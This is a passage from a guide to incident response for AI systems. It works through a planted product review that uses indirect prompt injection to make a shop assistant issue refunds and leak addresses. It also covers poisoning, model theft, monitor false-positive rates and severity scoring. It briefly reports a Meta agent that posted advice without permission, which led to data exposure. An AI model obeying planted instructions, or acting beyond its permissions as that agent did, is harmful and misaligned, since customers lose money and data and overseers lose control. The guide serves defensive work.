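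The 38.3 per cent therefore mostly describes faults, and it predates the wide use of agents. The share could be higher for attacks, since attackers try to avoid monitors, but no database contains the attacks that nobody noticed. The study is still a good reason not to handle human reports last, because only 6.6 per cent of human-reported generative-AI incidents were false alarms, compared with 11.0 per cent of those from monitors. Human reports were harder to route, and 14.3 per cent had to change teams. Monitors often put the name of the failing service in the ticket. To make human reports easier to route, the shop's complaint form should at least ask for the order number and the time.

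### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the assistant handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless requests.

- Real alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8 per cent

Eleven alerts in twelve are false, even though the classifier classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless requests correctly. At five minutes each, the alerts would take about 91 hours a day to check, or more than eleven eight-hour shifts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, a 2025 paper on testing AI systems for failures of every kind, warns that false positives wear analysts out and can mask real incidents.

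Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. Even if the classifier caught all 100 attacks, that share would be 9 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 per cent instead would raise it to 47 per cent.

The shop can also add a second check, such as whether the conversation led to a refund that the customer had not requested. Suppose this check passes 90 per cent of the real alerts and 2 per cent of the false ones. Analysts then see 81 real alerts and 20 false ones, so 80 per cent are real. But the shop misses nine attacks in addition to the ten that the classifier missed. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. Language models can also do this filtering, but the model tested in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) closed a third to a half of the alerts that contained evidence of an attack.

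Microsoft's 11.0 per cent and the shop's 92 per cent measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Microsoft's monitors were better. Many of those monitors tracked totals. One raised an alarm when more than 4 per cent of calls failed within an hour, so a single alarm could cover thousands of requests. The shop's classifier judges a million requests a day separately and can be wrong about any of them.

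### Attack, drift or ordinary fault

An alert can be accurate even when no attacker caused it. In the incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, faulty graphics processors could make a model produce gibberish, and broken content filters let harmful text through. An analyst could mistake either for the result of an attack. The following clues help distinguish faults from attacks, though none is conclusive on its own.

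| Clue | Attack | Drift | Ordinary fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | With a new account, document or pattern of requests | Gradual, over weeks or months | Soon after an update or a hardware failure |
| Affected requests | Those that share an input or a target | A broad group, such as questions about new products | Those on one server, version or setting |
| Beneficiary | Usually someone | No one in particular | No one in particular |
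| What stops it | Removing the input or blocking its source | Newer training data | Reversing the change or replacing the part |

The kettle case shows that the clues can be misleading. The refunds began on 3 November, the day after the shop raised the refund limit, which suggests a configuration fault. They also went to whichever customers asked about kettles, so nobody obviously gained.

A controlled comparison can resolve this. The analyst sets up a copy of the assistant with a dummy refund tool and asks it the kettle question 100 times with the review among the retrieved documents and 100 times without it. If the review works one time in twenty, the first batch should contain about five refund requests and the second none. Repeating the test with the old £20 limit would produce requests at about the same rate, but the payment system would reject those above £20. The analyst could then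 conclude that the review caused the requests and the new limit allowed refunds above £20 to be paid.

The analyst should rule out a stolen customer account before forming a theory about the model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on models. This finding is a weaker reason to doubt that someone planted a review, because writing one takes almost no effort.

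Drift is harder to tell from data poisoning. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Vulnerability Database, an open catalogue, puts drift under "performance" and poisoning under "security". However, both can first appear as the same fall in accuracy. Suppose the shop's fraud detector used to miss 5 per cent of frauds and now misses 9 per cent. If the misses have risen across all regions and products, customers or fraudsters have probably changed their habits. If nearly all the extra misses involve one seller, the analyst should find out who supplied the recent training examples about that seller. A new product line could also concentrate the errors, so the training records are better evidence of the cause than the pattern of errors.

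Few SOC analysts can decide alone whether an alert is an incident and what kind it is. The shop should name a machine-learning engineer for them to call, and let the analysts record a cause as "suspected" until the evidence improves. While money is still going out, the shop should treat a suspected attack as a real one.

### Counting failed attempts

Any public assistant receives a steady stream of jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Pustozerova and colleagues use an international standard's definition of an attack as any attempt to damage, expose, steal or misuse an asset. A jailbreak that the assistant refuses can therefore be an attack without being an incident. If the shop opened a record for every refusal, at 200 a day, it would have 73,000 records a year and learn little from them.

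The organization should count attack attempts in bulk, by day, technique and account. It should open an incident when an attempt succeeds, when one reaches data or tools, or when several form a campaign.

Software has to check whether each attempt succeeded, including the attempts that no person reads. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, 200 attempts a day give an 18 per cent chance of at least one success in a day and a 75 per cent chance in a week. The software has to check the model's output, the documents the model retrieved and the tools it called, because the text of an attempt cannot show whether it worked.

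The shop also needs a working definition of a campaign. Reasonable signs are the same unusual wording from several accounts, or one account that rewrites its prompt after each refusal and keeps asking for refunds. A jump in the daily count is weaker evidence. If attempts were independent and averaged 200 a day, the count would usually fall between about 172 and 228, so 260 would stand out. But real attempts come in bursts, for instance after someone posts a new jailbreak online, so the shop should set its threshold from its own past counts.

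### Finding the affected components

If an alert is real, the analyst follows the trace from the refund back to the review, then checks where else the review has been used. The shop may have a second assistant that summarises reviews for its buyers, or a training set that includes reviews.

This search takes longer when the system is an agent. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an incident involving an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, whereas one in a simpler system may involve only a single input and output. They recommend logging memory reads and writes, which can reveal tampering, and recording which agent delegated work to which.

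### Choosing a category

Some schemes classify an incident by the attacker's technique, and others by the part of the system involved. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from a US non-profit, classifies by technique and groups techniques by the attacker's goal, which it calls a tactic. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, also classifies by attack. CoSAI sorts incidents into five domains: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction.

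| Scheme | Classification of the kettle review | What it helps the shop decide |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then AI agent tool invocation | Which similar cases and defences to look up |
| NIST's taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection against a deployed generative system, violating integrity, by an attacker who controls only a document | Which safeguards the attacker had to get past |
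| CoSAI's domains | Deployment incident, indirect prompt injection | Which team to call |

Two ATLAS techniques are necessary because the attack had two steps. The first was the planted review, which fits the definition of indirect prompt injection on the *Indirect* page of MITRE D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences. The second was the refund, which fits D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a page that covers attackers who use their access to an agent to call its tools. With only the first label, the record would not show that the attack moved money.

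CoSAI's five domains are simpler to use but loosely defined. The data domain includes both fake reviews in training data and tampering with a system's inputs, so a hurried analyst could easily file the kettle review there. The document's summary gives a different, four-group classification that does not mention prompt injection by name. None of the five domains covers the shop's payment system, where the loss occurred.

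The shop can use more than one classification scheme. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions, but that conflicting definitions of an incident create conflicting legal duties. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes separate fields for the type of incident, the affected system, its severity and its cause. With separate fields, the shop could record "indirect prompt injection" as the technique and "review store, assistant, payment system" as the components, and an analyst could correct one without changing the other.

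Busy people often leave extra fields empty. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, offers several optional classifications, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill them in inconsistently. The shop should require only the technique and components fields and make the rest optional.

The record should also state which version of a scheme the analyst used. ATLAS now has monthly releases, and a recent phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). Without a version number, readers can't tell whether a rise in recorded uses of a technique reflects more attacks or a newly added label.

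### Opening the record and naming an owner

NIST advises organisations to declare an incident when the known and assumed facts meet written criteria, after considering known false positives. For the shop, one criterion could be that text from an outsider changed what the assistant did with a tool or private data. Analysts also need evidence before dismissing an alert as a known false positive. If they always close refund alerts marked "promised by telephone", an attacker who can edit the order notes could add that phrase, so analysts should look for a record of the call.

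Software can open a ticket for every serious alert, as NIST suggests, and the analyst turns it into an incident record once the alert meets the criteria. The record should include the time and source of the first signal, the trace IDs, the affected components, the category and how certain it is, and a severity rating.

The case also needs one named owner. In CoSAI's example division of duties, a machine-learning engineer declares an incident and the incident commander is accountable for the decision. The kettle case involves the reviews, assistant and payments teams, and each could reasonably assume another was handling it. The shop could make the SOC analyst on duty the owner until someone else accepts the case in writing.

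### One incident or many

The planted review caused 11 refunds, which the shop could count as 11 incidents or one. Sidhu and colleagues list two related open problems: whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many people. The AI Incident Database groups reports by event. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, about four reports per incident. It also has a category for variants, which are similar events involving the same systems.

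A practical rule for a SOC is to merge alerts that share a cause and can be handled with one response. The 11 refunds are then one incident. A second review with the same wording, posted by another account that afternoon, belongs to the same incident because the same team would remove both reviews and fix the same weakness. If someone copies the text in January, after the shop has closed the case, the shop should open a new incident and link it to the old one. The recurrence shows that the repair failed, and reopening the old record would hide the date it failed.

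An attacker might use a noisy stream of refund attempts to hide a quieter theft of customer data, and an analyst who merged all of that afternoon's alerts into one incident would miss the theft. Each alert should keep its own entry inside the incident so that an analyst can separate them later.

The number of incidents also depends heavily on these choices. A manager could halve it by merging more freely, without making anyone safer. The shop should therefore report it alongside the number of affected customers, the money lost and the bulk count of failed attempts.

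### Recording near misses

Definitions of an incident differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

The shop can reserve the term "near miss" for attacks that got past at least one safeguard before something else stopped them. Refused jailbreaks stay in the bulk count, because there are so many that counting each as a near miss would make the records useless. A refund request that the payment system rejects gets its own record, because the review behind it has already got past the model. The shop should open that record as an incident, since the attack reached a tool and the next refund request may go through. An analyst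 can relabel it a near miss once the review is gone and a search has found no harm.

If the review was already online before 3 November, anyone who checked such records for rejected refunds before raising the limit would have seen that only the limit was stopping the attack.

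## Rating how serious an incident is

A SOC usually has several open incidents and too few people to work on all of them properly. NIST therefore advises against handling incidents in the order they arrive. It calls evaluating risk and priority perhaps the most critical decision in the response.

### Vulnerability, incident and urgency

People often confuse three ratings. The severity of a vulnerability is how much harm an attacker could do through it, and how easily. The severity of an incident is how much harm a particular attack has done or could still do. Urgency is how fast the situation will get worse if nobody acts. The severity of the shop's vulnerability hasn't changed since the assistant went live, but there was no incident to rate until someone planted a review.

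An incident's severity can also differ from its urgency. If an attacker finished copying the shop's fraud detector three weeks ago, the loss may be serious, but acting tonight will do little to reduce it. A doubtful £20 refund is trivial, but someone should copy the log that explains it if the system will delete that log at midnight. Under NIST's guide, reviewers should estimate severity and urgency separately, then set the priority based on the incident's scope, likely impact and time-critical nature, and on the resources available.

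Expert opinion about vulnerabilities is a poor guide to which incidents appear in incident data. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compared an expert ranking of 20 risks with a large collection of incidents, which had enough data to compare 17 of them. Prompt injection ranked first among experts but twelfth in the incident data, while misinformation ranked thirteenth among experts but second in the data. Cohen's kappa was 0.20, with an uncertainty interval that included zero, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance. The incident ranks are also very uncertain (anywhere from fourth to eighteenth for prompt injection). The experts may well be right about the danger, but an analyst shouldn't copy a vulnerability's rating into an incident record.

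An alert's severity label is a poor guide to how serious an incident is. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025) reports that Microsoft's monitoring product rates a jailbreak attempt Medium whether or not the filter blocked it. The product gives a High rating to any connection from Tor, a network that hides users' addresses and has legitimate uses. These labels help to sort a queue of alerts before anyone knows what happened.

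### The conventional scales

NIST's previous *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) rated an incident by its functional impact, information impact and recoverability. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in force since April 2017, adopted these three criteria for reports from US federal agencies and defined levels for each.

Functional impact ranges from no impact to the loss of a critical service. Information impact records what the attacker took, corrupted or destroyed, such as personal data, trade secrets or administrators' passwords. Recoverability has four levels. In a "regular" case, the organisation can predict the recovery time and manage with its existing resources. In a "supplemented" case, it can predict the time but needs more resources. In an "extended" case, it can't predict the time and needs outside help. An incident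 is "not recoverable" if, for example, the attacker has published sensitive data.

The kettle review would score low on all three ratings. It had a minimal impact on a critical service (if the shop counts payments as critical), there was no known loss of data, and recovery was regular. None of the ratings covers the money that went out, so the shop would have to add that itself.

Revision 3 has no such scale. NIST explains that the details of incident response change too often, and vary too much between organisations, to be captured in a single static publication. The guide instead suggests factors an organisation can use to build its own scale: how critical the asset is, the functional and data impacts, how far the attack has progressed, who the attacker is, and how recoverable the incident is.

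CISA combines similar factors in its National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS), which produces a number from 0 to 100. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the formula as a weighted arithmetic mean. If each factor *i* has a weight *w* and a score *s* from 0 to 100, the result is

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* uses example values that differ from the government's, and recommends that organisations choose their own. The weights and scores below are therefore invented for the shop.

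| Factor | The kettle review | Weight | Score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Minimal, on a critical service | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Observed activity | The attack has already produced refunds | 15 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Location of the activity | A financial system | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Type of attacker | Unknown | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Information impact | None known | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Recoverability | Regular | 10 | 0 | 0 |
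| Other sectors' dependence on the victim | None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential national impact | None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 3,100 |

The score is 3,100 ÷ 100 = 31. Without the last two factors, which concern the country rather than the shop, it would be 3,100 ÷ 80, or about 39.

CISA then converts the score into a priority level. From lowest to highest, the levels are Baseline (divided into Negligible and Minor), Low, Medium, High, Severe and Emergency. They describe an incident's likely effect on public health, national security, the economy and similar national concerns. A Medium incident may affect these, a High one is likely to have a demonstrable impact, and a Severe one is likely to have a significant impact. An Emergency poses an imminent threat to lives, government stability or wide-scale critical infrastructure. Under these definitions, nearly every incident at a shop is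 Baseline, even an attack that bankrupts it. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre also rates incidents from a national point of view, using factors such as the affected population and the financial impact (IT Brew, 2025).

At any scale, the weighted mean can hide one disastrous answer among several mild ones, because no factor can add more points than its weight. In the shop's version, even the worst possible loss of information adds only 15 points out of 100. The security company LIFARS (2018) also notes that CISA did not intend NCISS as an absolute measure, since organisations weigh the factors differently, and that the system does not account for several compromises at the same time.

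### Microsoft's ratings for AI vulnerabilities

Microsoft publishes a severity classification for vulnerabilities in AI systems, which its security team uses to triage reports from researchers. The ratings, from least to most severe, are Low, Moderate, Important and Critical. In the table, "confidential" also covers Microsoft's "highly confidential" class.

| Vulnerability | Condition | Severity |
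|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or an altered input that exposes another user's data or performs privileged actions for that user | No user interaction | Critical |
| | Some user interaction | Important |
| Model theft | Confidential model | Critical |
| | General / public model | Important / Low |
| Reconstructing training records, or inferring a person's sensitive attributes from them | Confidential data | Important |
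| | General / public data | Moderate / Low |
| Membership inference, or inferring sensitive properties of the whole dataset | Confidential data | Moderate |
| | General or public data | Low |
| Extracting another user's input | Confidential input | Important |
| | General or public input | Low |

Severity here depends more on the consequence than on the technique, so prompt injection has no fixed rating. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced Microsoft's scheme in 2023, explains that a manipulated answer matters more if other people see it or if it affects decisions about them. If only the attacker sees it, the scheme does not treat the flaw as a security vulnerability. This is a sensible way to keep thousands of harmless jailbreaks out of the queue.

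An attack that requires user interaction is rated lower, presumably because the victim may not do what it depends on. General scoring systems make the same distinction. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that a revision of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) added an explicit metric for it. Leaks through the model itself are rated by how sensitive the data is and how much the attacker learns. Reconstructing a confidential record rates above membership inference because it reveals the record itself. Both count only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the result.

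The shop's flaw lets an attacker trigger a refund on another customer's order, so it is either Critical or Important. The attack requires the customer to ask about a kettle, and the rating depends on whether that counts as user interaction. Critical seems the better rating, because Microsoft's examples of interaction involve clicks and the customer is only using the assistant normally. Another assessor could reasonably choose Important.

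Microsoft does not rate the severity of content problems, such as hate speech, election falsehoods or encouragement of self-harm. It decides only whether they are in scope for investigation. Suppose an attacker gets the shop's assistant to tell customers that a recalled heater is safe. The ratings in the table would not apply because no data or money is stolen, even though a customer who believed the assistant could have a house fire.

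The current classification also has no category for poisoning, which means manipulating a model during training, although Microsoft's general rules still cover direct tampering with stored weights. The 2023 scheme had such a category, and Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) described poisoning in Microsoft's earlier guidance on triaging machine-learning threats. Because the current classification rates vulnerabilities, it does not count victims or losses, so the shop's rating would be the same after one refund or ten thousand.

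### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a numerical score for agents called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. It starts from a CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10. Both systems use the same bands, which *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) gives as Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. OWASP then adds an uplift, on the theory that an agent's abilities multiply the damage from an ordinary flaw:

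uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

An assessor scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. Here is one reasonable assessment of the shop's assistant.

| Factor | The shop's assistant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Pays refunds without a person's agreement | 1 |
| Tools | Can change data, within a narrow range | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Text directly triggers refunds | 1 |
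| Context | Uses a few signals, such as the current order | 0.5 |
| Unpredictability | Varies widely, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Good logs but no visible reasoning | 0.5 |
| Memory | Lasts for one conversation | 0.5 |
| Changing identity | Always uses the same account | 0 |
| Other agents | None | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | 0 |
| Sum | | 5.0 |

Suppose the flaw has a CVSS score of 5.3, which is Medium. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if the vulnerability is under active attack, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The uplift is 4.7 × 0.5 × 1.00 = 2.35, which raises the score to 7.65. This rounds to 7.7, or High. When the uplift is large, OWASP advises the organisation to restrict the agent rather than only patch the flaw. That is good advice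 for the shop because its flaw has no permanent patch.

The AIVSS score itself deserves less trust. Of OWASP's first seven worked examples, two have a Critical CVSS score and six have a Critical AIVSS score, so the uplift removes much of the difference between the examples. The mitigation factor can also take the AIVSS score below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a floor. OWASP's example of tool misuse has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9, but strong safeguards would reduce the AIVSS score to 6.6.

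An assessor's choices can also affect the rating more than the facts do. If an employee had to approve every refund, autonomy would fall to 0 and the shop's score to 7.2, which is still High. But an assessor who also counted the approval as a partial mitigation would get 6.0, which is Medium. OWASP warns that the scores show only a rank order, so users should compare bands rather than decimals and never average scores. The formula itself adds and multiplies such scores, so the same warning applies to it.

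A responder also learns very little about an incident from its AIVSS score. If someone had already demonstrated the exploit, the shop's score would have been 7.6 the day before the attack and 7.7 during it.

### Meta's "Sev 1"

Large operators have internal incident scales, and the press sometimes reports a rating. In 2026 Meta gave an incident involving an AI agent its second-highest rating, "Sev 1", according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which relies on reporting by The Information. An engineer had asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee who followed the advice exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted more than two hours according to ITPro, and almost two according to The Verge's *A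 rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

Meta confirmed that an incident took place. Press accounts give its rating but not the criteria behind it, so other organisations cannot apply Meta's scale. The accounts do show that a company can rate an incident near the top of its scale even when there was no attacker and a person, not the agent, took the harmful step. "Sev 1" is the highest level in many organisations but not at Meta, so the shop should use words rather than numbers for its levels.

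Few public severity ratings are available for comparison. Agarwal and Nene found no field for severity in either of the two main databases of AI incidents. Their own four-level scale for critical infrastructure runs from brief slowdowns to nationwide outages. It would suit a telephone network but does not readily cover fraud or data leaks.

### A four-level scale for the shop

The shop needs a scale that an analyst can apply in a few minutes with incomplete facts. The scale below uses five criteria: impact, blast radius, the system's permissions, reversibility and whether the attack is continuing. The amounts suit a medium-sized shop; a bank or a hospital would choose different ones.

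| Level | Impact | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No confirmed harm, or a loss under £100 | One customer or employee |
| Medium | A loss of £100 to £10,000, or exposure of ordinary personal data | 2 to 100 customers |
| High | A loss of £10,000 to £1 million, or exposure of passwords, health details or trade secrets | More than 100 customers, or several services |
| Critical | A loss over £1 million, or danger to life or health | Most customers, or other organisations' systems |

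1. The analyst rates impact and blast radius and takes the higher level.
2. The analyst raises the rating by one level if the shop cannot undo the harm. It can replace money, but it cannot make published data secret again.
3. The analyst raises the rating by one more level if the attack may be continuing and the system's permissions would allow harm at the next level.

The highest rating is critical. Taking the higher rating instead of an average prevents a mild answer from cancelling a bad one. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reproduces a similar table, which combines a system's importance to the organisation's mission with the effect on public well-being. The result is high if the system is essential or the effect is irreversible, whatever the other answer is.

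The third step raises the severity rating only while the system's permissions still allow damage. Assistants that can send money or read every customer's record often need this increase, while those that can only answer questions rarely do. Limiting the refunds an assistant can issue therefore lowers the severity of future incidents as well as their cost.

The incident lead may raise or lower the rule's rating by one level but must record the reason. The rule can overrate harm that is widespread but trivial. For example, it rates a 10p overcharge to most customers as Critical.

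### How the rating changes

Ratings made in the first hour are often wrong. NCTCOG's *Incident Categorization*, a template for local governments in Texas, says to expect frequent changes to the classification as the team learns more. The table below shows how the rating might change in the kettle case. The last two rows assume that the assistant can also look up customers' addresses.

| What the shop knows | Reasoning | Rating |
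|---|---|---|
| A customer asks about a £64 refund, and nobody knows the cause | One small loss is Low, but the assistant can still pay refunds | Medium |
| The model read the planted review in 220 conversations. The shop removes it and suspends refunds before counting the losses | At worst, 220 refunds of £100 make £22,000 | High |
| The logs show 11 refunds that nobody requested | The loss is at most £1,100, among 11 customers | Medium |
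| A second review, still online, has made the assistant send 40 addresses to the attacker's website | Ordinary data from 40 people is Medium, the shop cannot undo the leak, and the assistant can read every address | Critical |
| The shop removes the second review, and the logs show no other leak | The attack has stopped, but the leak is irreversible | High |

The rating fell when the shop counted the refunds and rose again when it found the leak. Keeping the rating high throughout would have kept too many people on the case, but the shop would have missed the leak if it had closed the case at the third row. The record should include every rating, with its time, the reasons for it and the name of the person who made it. A second person should agree before anyone lowers a rating from High or Critical, because a tired team has a motive to lower it.

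The stolen fraud detector is a trade secret, so its theft starts at High. The shop cannot make the model secret again, which raises the rating to Critical, the same as Microsoft's rating for a confidential model. The theft may also lead to further attacks. Marshall and colleagues point out that someone with a copy of a model can develop attacks on the original entirely offline, so the shop would see no failed attempts before a successful fraud. If the model were a public one that the shop had barely changed, no secret would be lost and the rating would be Low. Even for the confidential model, urgency depends on when the theft happened. Copying in progress needs an immediate response, while a theft from last month mainly requires senior staff to make decisions about replacing the model.

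Suppose a seller has contaminated the fraud detector's training data so that it approves the seller's fraudulent orders. If the shop discovers this before putting the model into service, there is no loss and the rating is Low. If the model has been in service for six weeks and fraud has cost £30,000, the rating is High. It stays High while the model is running, unless the loss could plausibly exceed £1 million before the team next reviews the rating. The harm is reversible because the shop can retrain from clean data. If no clean copy exists and nobody can tell which records are false, the second step raises the rating to Critical.

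### What each level triggers

NIST distinguishes two ways of stepping up a response. Escalation generally means adding resources or extending time frames, while elevation means involving more senior managers. An incident may need only one of these. For example, a difficult technical fault may need three more engineers, while the existing team may be able to handle a leak of one celebrity's order history once a director is involved.

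These defaults would suit the shop.

| Level | Escalation | Elevation | Next review of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A SOC analyst handles it in working hours | None beyond the weekly summary | When a new fact arrives |
| Medium | A machine-learning engineer and the system's owner join the same day | The SOC manager hears the same day | Daily |
| High | The response team starts at once, at any hour | The head of security and a lawyer hear within an hour | Every four hours |
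| Critical | All necessary staff join, with outside specialists if needed | The chief executive hears within 30 minutes | Every hour |

Analysts can use urgency to adjust how fast the team responds, but they should not change the severity rating for that purpose. If they have to rate a small incident "High" to get a log copied tonight, the ratings will soon stop reflecting how serious incidents are. Analysts also should not use the severity rating to decide whether the law requires a report, since laws set their own thresholds. A data leak that the organization rates "Medium" may still have a legal reporting deadline.

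### Slow, scattered and unknown harm

Severity scales work best for attacks that do obvious damage quickly. If an attacker extracts one £20 refund a day for a year, each alert is rated Low, but the total loss is £7,300, which is Medium. The shop should rate the total loss since the attack began. This requires someone to notice that the refunds are connected, so it is worth searching periodically for groups of Low incidents with a shared cause.

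An incident may also seriously harm customers without costing the organisation any money, as when a shop's assistant gives bad advice to thousands of people. The blast-radius column includes some of this harm if the analyst counts everyone affected, not just the complaints.

An incident is hardest to rate when its extent is unknown. In the kettle case, the analyst could calculate a worst case because the logs listed every conversation that included the review. If they had not, and 30,000 conversations had taken place since the review appeared, the worst case would have been £3 million in refunds and the rating would have been Critical. Managers would soon ignore Critical ratings if every gap in the logs produced one.

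A random sample can narrow the range quickly. If the analyst checks 300 of the 30,000 conversations and finds no unrequested refund, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent contain one. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. That leaves at most about 300 refunds, or £30,000, and the rating falls to High. Sampling works less well for rare but terrible events. A single leaked password file could easily be missing from the 300, so the analyst should search for it directly.

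If the team can neither put a limit on an incident's extent nor estimate it from a sample, the record should give a range, such as "Medium to Critical, extent unknown". A single provisional rating would give managers false confidence. The team can respond at the upper level until a set time, when a named person must decide again.

### Do raters agree?

A severity scale is of limited use if two analysts rate the same incident differently. The studies below cover related subjects, but none asked SOC analysts to rate attacks on machine-learning systems.

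Agreement was high in a test of OWASP's score. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examined a protocol through which AI agents make payments. After two practice examples, eight people from universities and industry assessed threats to the protocol using 11 CVSS metrics and OWASP's ten factors, and the researchers calculated the severity bands from their answers. These matched the original assessor's bands in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5 per cent), and pairs of raters agreed exactly 92.3 per cent of the time. The figures do not correct for chance, though, and raters will agree easily if most threats fall in the same band, as they do in OWASP's own examples.

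Even specialists disagree over individual metrics. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* (2025) reports that NIST and CISA made the same choices 87.5 per cent of the time. In one case they disagreed only over whether a vulnerability's effects reached beyond the affected component, but a single difference of that kind can move a score into another severity band.

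Judging harm directly seems to be harder. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, including how severe the potential harm was. A single expert's severity ratings had a reliability of 0.186, so real differences between the responses explained only about 19 per cent of the variation in ratings. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised the reliability to 0.406. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, and they disagreed systematically because they held different views of what such an AI should do. More training on the same scale would not remove such disagreements.

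Ratings at the top of the scale also caused disagreement in *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in medical notes written by AI. A physician graded 20 facts that language models had already graded with the same written rubric. The two agreed on 14 and never differed by more than one grade. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.63. But of the seven facts the models had rated critical, the physician rated only three critical. The sample is small and the physician had written the rubric, so the study mainly suggests where rating errors might occur. An organisation that lets a language model assign severity should check its Critical ratings first.

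*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who coded AI incidents involving children. On a random sample of 150 incidents, agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for flags marking the worst cases. Causes can be easier to label than harm. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers relabelled 31 production incidents by root cause, and about 90 per cent of the labels matched the originals (kappa 0.89). The engineers used a four-category rulebook that the researchers had revised after a pilot.

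These studies differ in subject as well as method, so they cannot prove that one kind of question is better. But they are consistent with the idea that people agree more readily on facts than on how bad something is. The shop's analysts should therefore answer questions such as "How many customers?" and "Can the assistant still pay refunds?" and use the written rule to set the severity level from the answers.

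The shop can test its severity scale in an afternoon by having two analysts separately rate 20 old incidents, using only the facts available in the first hour of each, and then compare their ratings. Disagreements between Medium and High matter most, because that rating decides whether the response team starts work at night. The shop can rewrite any definition that proves vague, but if the analysts disagree about how much harm the company should tolerate, a senior manager has to settle the question before the next incident.

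## Containing the attack and restoring the service

The shop removed the planted review and suspended refunds before it had counted its losses. Both actions are containment, which stops an attack from continuing or spreading but leaves the underlying weakness in place. If the shop resumed refunds, the assistant might still follow instructions in another planted review.

Microsoft divides its response into three stages. In the first hour, responders reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for the wider pattern and extend the blocks to related items. There may be thousands of these, so software has to do most of the searching. Finally, they fix the problem at its source, which can take much longer. For the shop, the second stage would mean searching the reviews of every product for instructions to the assistant.

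### Ten containment actions

The table lists the actions roughly from mildest to most drastic. The speeds are estimates for a team that has prepared and practised each one.

| Action | Speed | Side effects | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter an input | Minutes | Blocks harmless messages with similar wording | Yes |
| Limit request rates | Minutes | Slows down heavy but honest users | Yes |
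| End a session | Seconds | The user loses the conversation | No, but the user can start another |
| Suspend an account | Seconds | Locks out the real owner if someone stole the account | Yes |
| Revoke a key | Seconds, plus the time to install a new one | Breaks every program that uses the key | No, the team has to issue a new key |
| Disable a tool | Seconds to minutes | Employees have to do the tool's work | Yes |
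| Quarantine documents | Minutes, or longer if copies exist | The model loses any true information in them | Yes, if the team keeps them |
| Reset memory | Seconds | Erases useful notes along with false ones | Only from a copy |
| Return to an earlier model | Minutes to hours | Brings back faults that the newer model had fixed | Yes |
| Take the service offline | Seconds to minutes | Every user loses the service | Yes, apart from the lost business |

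Which action is milder depends on how widely the team applies each one. Hiding one review is milder than suspending a customer's account, but quarantining the whole review store would prevent the assistant from answering most product questions.

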